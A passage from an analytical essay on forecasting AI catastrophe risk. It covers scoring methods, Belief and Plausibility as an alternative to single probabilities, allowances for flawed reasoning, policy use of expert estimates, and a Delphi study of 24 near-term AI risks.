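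More seriously, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting a shared mistake. If the Institute had scored the Mathematical Olympiad question this way, someone who predicted that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by July 2025 would have got a perfect score. Most of the tournament's forecasters did make the same mistake about AI progress.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side certainly has a star, so Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports rolling a star, is 1/6. Two sides certainly have no star, so Plausibility, the degree to which the evidence leaves room for one, is 4/6. The gap between the two is ignorance. A person who judges only by the three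 visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

The same probability can therefore reflect very different views. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 25% may have 25% Belief in extinction, 75% in survival and no ignorance. Another may have only 0.1% Belief in extinction and 0.3% in survival, with the remaining 99.6% being ignorance. Both arrive at 25% because they give extinction a third of the weight they give survival, but only the second should expect new evidence to change the estimate greatly. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

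These questions might have shown whether the two sides of the tournament disagreed about the case for extinction or the case against it, but combining the answers is harder. Suppose all 29 AI experts had given extinction a Belief of 3%, and an analyst treated them as independent. If the experts were ignorant about the other 97%, Lohn's rules would give a combined Belief of 59%. If each instead assigned the other 97% to survival, one of those rules would give practically zero. But the experts had discussed the same arguments, so they were not independent. For that case, Lohn recommends a form of averaging, which would leave the combined Belief at 3%.

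Belief and Plausibility also can't be tested by counting outcomes the way probabilities can. Lohn accepts that nobody knows whether people would judge them more accurately than probabilities, and says his main aim is to describe and communicate risk better.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg still use probabilities, but argue that a risk estimate should allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for safety cases does this. The allowance affects small estimates most. For example, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%. If a forecaster is 99% sure of the reasoning behind that figure, and would say 0.1% if that reasoning were wrong, the overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.0001% + 0.01 × 0.1%, or about 0.0011%, which is 11 times as high. The same allowance would lower an estimate of 3% only to 2.97%.

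The tournament's results support allowing for the chance that the superforecasters' picture of AI progress is wrong. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all happened. But the results do not show what the risk would be if that picture is wrong, and the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about that risk.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Much of the evidence from the tournament supports them. Experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion, their records did not show which group to believe, and rewording the question changed the public's answers by a factor of a million. A government that adopted the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% as the official risk would have little evidence for trusting one group over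 the other.

Still, some decisions would be the same at either figure. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. In a world of about eight billion people, 0.38% and 3% correspond to about 30 million and 240 million expected deaths, and either would justify a large research programme. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and the decision to impose one could depend on which figure is used. It therefore seems reasonable to use the estimates for decisions that would be the same across the whole range of expert opinion, and to base costlier measures on conditions that someone can check, such as what an AI model can do in a laboratory.

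### A Delphi study of nearer risks

Estimates for smaller disasters within a few years are easier to test. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no new measures specific to AI.

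The highest figure was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. As in the tournament, the interval is for a summary of the group's answers, here the average. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

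These figures are hard to compare with the tournament's, though they look far higher. A $100 billion loss is a much smaller disaster than the death of 10% of humanity, and a few very high answers can raise an average without affecting a median. In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues also cite the tournament for a roughly 3% risk of extinction from AI. This is the experts' median, and they omit the superforecasters'.

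Events up to the end of 2030 will provide at least a weak test of the panel's estimates. The panel gave every risk more than a 5% chance even with some extra safeguards. Without those safeguards, its figures imply that the expected number of catastrophic outcomes among the 24 is at least two. If the risks were independent, the chance of none would be at most 11%. But the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI-designed disease could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If one event would trigger them all, the chance of none could be as high as 78.5%. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused a given loss, and whether new safeguards meant that the "no new measures" estimates no longer applied. The non-financial thresholds, such as "global democratic collapse", would be even harder to judge.
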